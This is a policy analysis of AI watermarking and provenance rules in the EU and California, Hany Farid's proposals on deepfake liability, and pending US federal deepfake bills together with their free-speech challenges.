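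About 190 organisations had signed by August, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's announcement that it would watermark Claude's text started the year's loudest argument about marking. Its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model often has several equally suitable words to choose from, and it normally picks one using a random number. The watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text matches the choices the key would have produced.

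A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a passage has 100 places where either of two words would do, and the key picks one. A person writing without the key would match it about 50 times, and would reach 80 matches less than once in a billion attempts. If someone then chose again at random in 40 places of the marked passage, about 80 matches would remain, so detection would still be almost certain. With only ten such places and four changed, about eight matches would remain, and unmarked text would have at least that many about one time in 18. Real edits do more damage, because changing one word also alters the calculation for the next few.

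The technology writer Gruber (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or quality to plant hidden clues. He pointed out that Anthropic had first promised a mark that "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response without explaining that the mark consisted of word choices. That complaint was fair, but the evidence on quality is against him. When Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users, their ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and raters who compared answers side by side saw none either. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied to critics that quality suffers only in very short texts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports her saying that the threshold was set at 200 tokens, or about 150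 words.

A better objection is that readers may infer too much from the mark. The Next Web (2026) emphasised that it shows only that Claude may have processed a text. Someone who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will get back a fully marked essay, because Claude chose every English word. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing from the duty to mark, but the copyright research centre CREATe observed that the exemption does not forbid them from marking text. Light proofreading will usually leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected. A teacher or employer who treats a positive result as proof of cheating would still wrong some honest writers, and would miss anyone who removed the mark by thoroughly rewriting the text.

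The rule also affects people outside Europe. Anthropic is applying the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit watermarking by region, and it attaches C2PA credentials to supported image files.

### California's marking rule

California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text, but it covers more of the stages a file passes through. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio that gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool that checks for it. The California Legislature passed the Act in 2024. An amendment, *AB 853* (2025), postponed its start from January 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers.

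| | EU, Article 50(2) | California |
|---|---|---|
| Media covered | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Marking duty began | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026; revised 30 September 2026 |
| Platforms | No duty under this provision | From 1 January 2027, must let users inspect provenance |
| Cameras and phones | No duty under this provision | From 2028, for qualifying devices |
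| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for smaller firms) | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

One violation that lasted a full year in California would cost about $1.8 million, a small sum for a large AI company but potentially ruinous for a small one. That difference matters more now that the Act covers small developers too. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the revision, SB 1000, which removed the threshold of one million monthly users and took effect on its enactment on 30 September.

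SB 1000 also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. Its author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels imply that everything unlabelled is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). Colman makes much the same complaint about watermarks. But hidden disclosures only postpone the problem, because platforms will have to tell users something when they inspect a file without one.

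The revised Act requires disclosures to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Metadata alone is unlikely to meet that test, and Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. The effect of the requirement therefore depends largely on how courts interpret "technically feasible". The Act also requires compatibility with specifications from an established standards body. C2PA's standard is the obvious candidate, though that wording does not name C2PA. Ibrahim had asked for this kind of interoperability.

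Open-source models remain the weak point that Colman identified. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has altered its system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. A licensee who gets a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But the developer does not have to look for violations, and a forger who downloads a model anonymously is unlikely to receive a notice.

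Industry opposition has softened. TechNet, a technology trade group, joined NetChoice and the California Chamber of Commerce in opposing the original bill, according to a 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By June 2026 TechNet was willing to support SB 1000 if lawmakers amended it, and the committee recorded no opposition. The mandate was already law, so companies had more to gain from making it workable and consistent with Europe's. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that helps people document abuses and belongs to C2PA, also backed the bill but asked for a change to its exemption for minor modifications such as cropping and resizing.

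The duties that have yet to take effect address the gap that McGregor complained about in 2023. According to Senator Josh Becker's office in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), large platforms must let users inspect provenance from January, and qualifying cameras and phones will begin embedding it in 2028. The camera rule may be the more contentious. If manufacturers turn embedding on by default, the law will depart from Ibrahim's position that people taking genuine pictures should opt in, and the World Privacy Forum's concerns will apply to anyone who buys a new phone.

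## Who should be liable: Hany Farid's proposals and the federal deepfake bills

Marking rules specify what companies must attach to a file, but not who pays when a fake still causes harm. Hany Farid has proposed to Congress, in unusual detail, that nearly everyone who earns money from a harmful deepfake should bear some of the cost, from the company that built the generator to the card network that took the payment.

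### Farid and GetReal

Farid taught at Dartmouth for twenty years before moving to Berkeley in 2019. He is best known for PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth launched in 2009 to match uploads against fingerprints of known child abuse images, even if the images have been slightly altered. Every serious internet platform now uses it, according to *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)* (Maiberg, 2026). Farid also co-founded GetReal, which sells deepfake detection.

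The senators did not hear about GetReal when Farid testified beside Ibrahim in November 2024. The chairman introduced him as a Berkeley professor, his prepared biography listed degrees, posts and fellowships but not the company, and he didn't mention it himself. He disclosed the tie afterwards, when he referred to "a company that I co-founded (GetReal Labs)" in a written answer to Senator Maria Cantwell about cloned voices. The printed record of the hearing includes that answer.

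Farid told the senators that provenance was the only technology that worked on billions of uploads a day, and that detectors were 90 to 95% accurate "on a good day". But the liability he proposed would give platforms and banks a strong reason to buy detectors.

### Duties at each stage

Farid's proposals began with researchers. Berkeley scientists had released pix2pix, open-source software that could turn a daytime scene into a night-time one, and others soon used it to build DeepNude, which made fake nude images from photographs of women. He thought the scientists should have foreseen this kind of misuse, and he wanted reviewers to consider such risks before research was published.

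Farid proposed three duties for companies that run AI generators. They should adopt the C2PA standard, including its backups for when credentials are stripped. They should use one model to refuse prompts for sexual images of real people and another to catch any that get through. And they should identify their customers, as banks must, so that investigators can trace them.

The undressing images Grok produced in January 2026 are a good argument for the filters, since a company ran that service and could have blocked them. None of the three duties closes the open-source gap, and Farid conceded to Senator Brian Schatz that he knew of no obvious way to label open-source output that people couldn't easily circumvent. The identity rule would also require a satirist mocking a powerful person to leave a name with the company, a drawback Farid did not discuss.

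To limit distribution, Farid wanted platforms to share a database of known non-consensual intimate images, as they do for child abuse material. He also wanted advertisers to refuse to appear beside such images, and payment firms to drop sites that mainly host or produce them. He cited Pornhub and Backpage, which both lost card payments, as precedents. Cutting off payments could work well against commercial "undressing" apps, which need to charge their customers. Farid wanted cloud and network companies to act too, but he called that step "more fraught". His caution is reasonable, because a hosting company that can cut off a neo-Nazi site can also cut off a lawful one, often without an appeal.

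When asked what an ordinary person can do to spot a fake, Farid said "nothing", because the flaws that give fakes away today will soon be gone. He suggested that families agree on a code word to protect against fake emergency calls, and that schools teach students how to judge information.

Senator Dan Sullivan asked the panel who should face the consequences. For child abuse material, Farid said, the person who made it, the AI company and the host should all go to jail. He did not want to jail a 12-year-old who had used an undressing app on a classmate. He put more of the blame on the company that advertised the app, the card networks that took payment and the search engine that listed it. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports favored a narrower rule covering tools that people overwhelmingly use for harm, since the maker of a general-purpose tool can't foresee every misuse. Ibrahim only asked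 whether social media companies were doing all they technically could.

In a written answer, Farid said AI companies should be held responsible for harms they "knew or should have known" were coming from their products. This standard is close to negligence. It would cover more than deliberate harm, but it would not make a company liable for every misuse regardless of how careful it had been.

### What changed between 2019 and 2026

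Farid's interest in platform accountability predates today's AI generators. He testified at a House hearing on consumer protection online in October 2019, and Congressional Digest printed his testimony as *Holding Tech Companies Accountable* in a debate on regulating websites (Farid, 2020). In 2024 he told senators that the people warning that guardrails would destroy innovation had told "these same lies" about social media for 25 years.

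His doubts about his own ability to spot fakes by eye are more recent. In 2024 he said he was still "pretty good" at it, though it was getting really hard. By June 2026 he had begun to fail his own tests, and PYMNTS quotes him as saying, "I feel like I'm going blind." He still trusted his full investigations, but these take time, and he put the half-life of an average social media post at under 90 seconds. In October, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported his estimate that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, though that figure must depend heavily on what counts as fake.

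All this supports Farid's preference for acting when a file is made, but it complicates his liability standard. If a leading forensic scientist can't identify a fake at a glance, a court will struggle to find that a platform should have known about one among billions of uploads. The standard fits generator companies better because they can test their own products. For platforms, a duty that starts when a victim reports an image is much easier to apply.

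### Section 230

Farid asked Congress to amend Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most liability for what users post. He wanted to "create some liability", so that companies would design for safety from the start, but he did not propose wording.

Section 230 protects companies from liability for material that someone else provides. A company whose own generator produced an image probably can't rely on that protection, although courts have not settled this. An amendment would therefore matter mostly for the platforms that distribute deepfakes. Section 230 also has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property law, so Congress can create liability under those laws without amending it.

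Courts have also been narrowing Section 230's protection. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the law is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Platforms can still win with it, but they may have to fight a lawsuit for longer first. Masnick and Beadon treat this as a serious loss in *section 230*, part of Techdirt's running coverage, because the law's main benefit was to end bad cases early. Their worry is fair for small sites, which may delete lawful posts to avoid legal bills. Farid would presumably welcome the pressure on large ones.

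### What the federal measures do

**The TAKE IT DOWN Act**, sponsored by Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, became law in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery, whether real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. Dorota Mani, whose 14-year-old daughter was a victim of deepfakes made by classmates, explained at the 2024 hearing why fast removal matters. Another family had asked Snapchat for eight months to remove images of their daughter, and Snapchat removed them within 24 hours of a call from Cruz. Klobuchar argued for the bill at the same hearing by citing a five-year-old figure that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic.

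Microsoft, which employed C2PA's chair, endorsed the bill in a joint letter with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group. The Initiative later criticised the removal rule as open to abuse. The Act sets no penalty for a false removal request, so someone could use one to take down a lawful picture.

**The NO FAKES Act** would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness. It would ban the distribution of unauthorised replicas and any product designed primarily to make them, a standard similar to Brookman's test. Because the right counts as intellectual property, Section 230 would not block claims against platforms. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $750,000 per work for platforms that make no good-faith effort to remove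 replicas. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, and lets users contest a removal.

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June. On 30 September its co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Cruz objected.

**The DEFIANCE Act** would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. A 2022 law already allows suits over real images. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, during the Grok scandal. It would help victims who can identify the culprit and pay a lawyer, but Mani pointed out that many can't afford a civil case.

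**The COPIED Act** would have NIST develop standards for provenance, watermarks and detection, and would ban tampering with provenance data. That could make it illegal for platforms to knowingly strip credentials. The bill would benefit Truepic, Adobe and Digimarc more than the other bills would.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made media of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. It exempts satire and news.

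The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a House bill from November 2025, would raise the penalties, including maximum fines, for fraud committed with AI. Farid's evidence suggests it would achieve little. He thought existing law should be enough to deal with fraud and child abuse material, and blamed the failures on limited police resources and inaction by platforms. Brookman added that many scammers are abroad, beyond the reach of American authorities.

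Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports Cruz's boast that TAKE IT DOWN was the only major AI bill to become law in this Congress. None of the other bills is known to have passed since. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Status | Company or group in favour | Against | Document |
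|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Law since May 2025 | Pindrop; Microsoft | | Pindrop's AI Action Plan comments, 2025; Microsoft's joint letter, November 2024 |
| NO FAKES Act | Passed committee, June 2026; blocked on Senate floor, September 2026 | YouTube; TikTok | NetChoice | Statements in Roll Call, June 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Passed Senate, January 2026 | | | |
| COPIED Act | Introduced | | | |
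| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Introduced | | | |
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Introduced | Pindrop | | Cerda's article, December 2025 |

Colman, Ibrahim and Farid have described the laws they want at length, but their cells are empty because they are not known to have taken a position on any of these six measures by name. YouTube and TikTok are platforms, although YouTube's owner, Google, has sat on C2PA's steering committee.

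### Should federal law override the states?

Farid told the Senate that a patchwork of state laws cannot regulate the internet effectively. He wanted national rules, coordinated with allies, and pointed to the EU, Britain and Australia as models. Colman warned in 2025 that overriding state laws would leave gaps.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Farid asked Congress to act and applauded the states that already had, while Colman objected to people losing protections they already have. A federal law that set a minimum and let states go further would meet Colman's concern and give Farid national rules, though not uniform ones. They would clearly disagree only if Congress passed a strong deepfake law that barred states from adding to it and Colman still objected.

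Congress spent much of 2025 on a proposal to stop states from regulating AI while putting little in place of their laws. Neither man's argument supports this. Cruz and Blackburn negotiated a five-year pause, but Blackburn then abandoned it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from the budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't itself repeal a state's law.

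In June 2026 Blackburn was negotiating a deal with the White House in which Congress would override state laws in limited areas and, in return, pass NO FAKES along with a children's online safety bill and age verification rules. Raw Story reports that Cruz told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. In September Cruz's objection stopped NO FAKES from passing on its own, so both the override of state laws and the main deepfake bill have stalled.

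Even NO FAKES would not have produced a single standard. The version introduced in 2025 would have overridden some state likeness laws but kept those in force at the start of that year, along with state laws on sexual and election deepfakes. Colman would probably support those exceptions. NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, complained that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised".

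### The free-speech objection

Cruz's objection probably doesn't reflect indifference to victims, since he wrote the law on intimate images. He asked whether NO FAKES could apply to the AI videos that Trump shares, or to satire from The Onion. In committee, Senators Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Alex Padilla, a Democrat, had also raised concerns about speech.

Ari Cohn of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, had made the constitutional case against election deepfake laws beside Colman at the April 2024 hearing. The First Amendment protects a great deal of false speech, and political speech most strongly. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat falsehood alone as a reason for punishment. Under an election deepfake law, officials or judges must decide, in the last weeks of a campaign, which fakes deceive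 voters and which only mock a candidate. If they wrongly suppress speech, nobody can undo the mistake after the vote. Opponents can answer a lie, and existing law covers defamation and fraud.

California tested this argument. In 2024 it passed one law that let people sue over deceptive election media and another that made large platforms remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged both. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law that October, calling it a hammer instead of a scalpel. In August 2025 he struck down the first law under the First Amendment and the second under Section 230. Congress could amend Section 230, but it can't override the First Amendment by statute, so the Protect Elections Act would still face much the same challenge, even though it is narrower than the first California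 law.

The fake Biden call gives Cohn's side some further support, because the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million under existing telephone rules. But a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges, and the telephone rules would not cover a video on social media.

NetChoice objects that NO FAKES would encourage platforms to delete too much. Colman's removal mandate carries the same risk. If a platform thinks there is a 1% chance that a video is an unauthorised replica, leaving it up has an expected cost of $7,500 at the maximum penalty, far more than an ordinary clip earns. Deleting it costs almost nothing. The bill's good-faith test makes the expected cost much lower for a platform that responds to complaints. Users can also contest removals, though NetChoice calls that process unworkable. The risk of excessive deletion is greatest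 on small sites that can't afford to argue about what good faith requires.

Farid conceded to the senators that it isn't illegal for a politician to lie and that policing political speech is "legally fraught", though he made exceptions for speech designed to interfere with an election or the transfer of power. Most of his proposals concern sexual images, fraud and product design, where the law allows more regulation. He also suggested that the government could require labels on AI-made content without judging its value. A label requirement is easier to defend than a ban, but Mendez also blocked a rule that would have required parody to carry a label so large that it could fill the screen. Ibrahim said platforms could promote content with clear origins "without suppressing anything else", which would address concerns about censorship but not sexual deepfakes.

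The next important ruling may concern the companies that make the tools. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes an Eighth Circuit case over a Minnesota law on "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures. The law imposes strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it neither knew nor had reason to know what a user was doing. In 1959 the Supreme Court rejected a similar rule for booksellers who unknowingly stocked obscene books, because they would have sold only what they had time to inspect. If the Eighth Circuit applies that reasoning to AI companies, states will have to prove some degree of fault. Farid's "knew or should have known" standard might then be enough, unless the judges require actual knowledge or recklessness.
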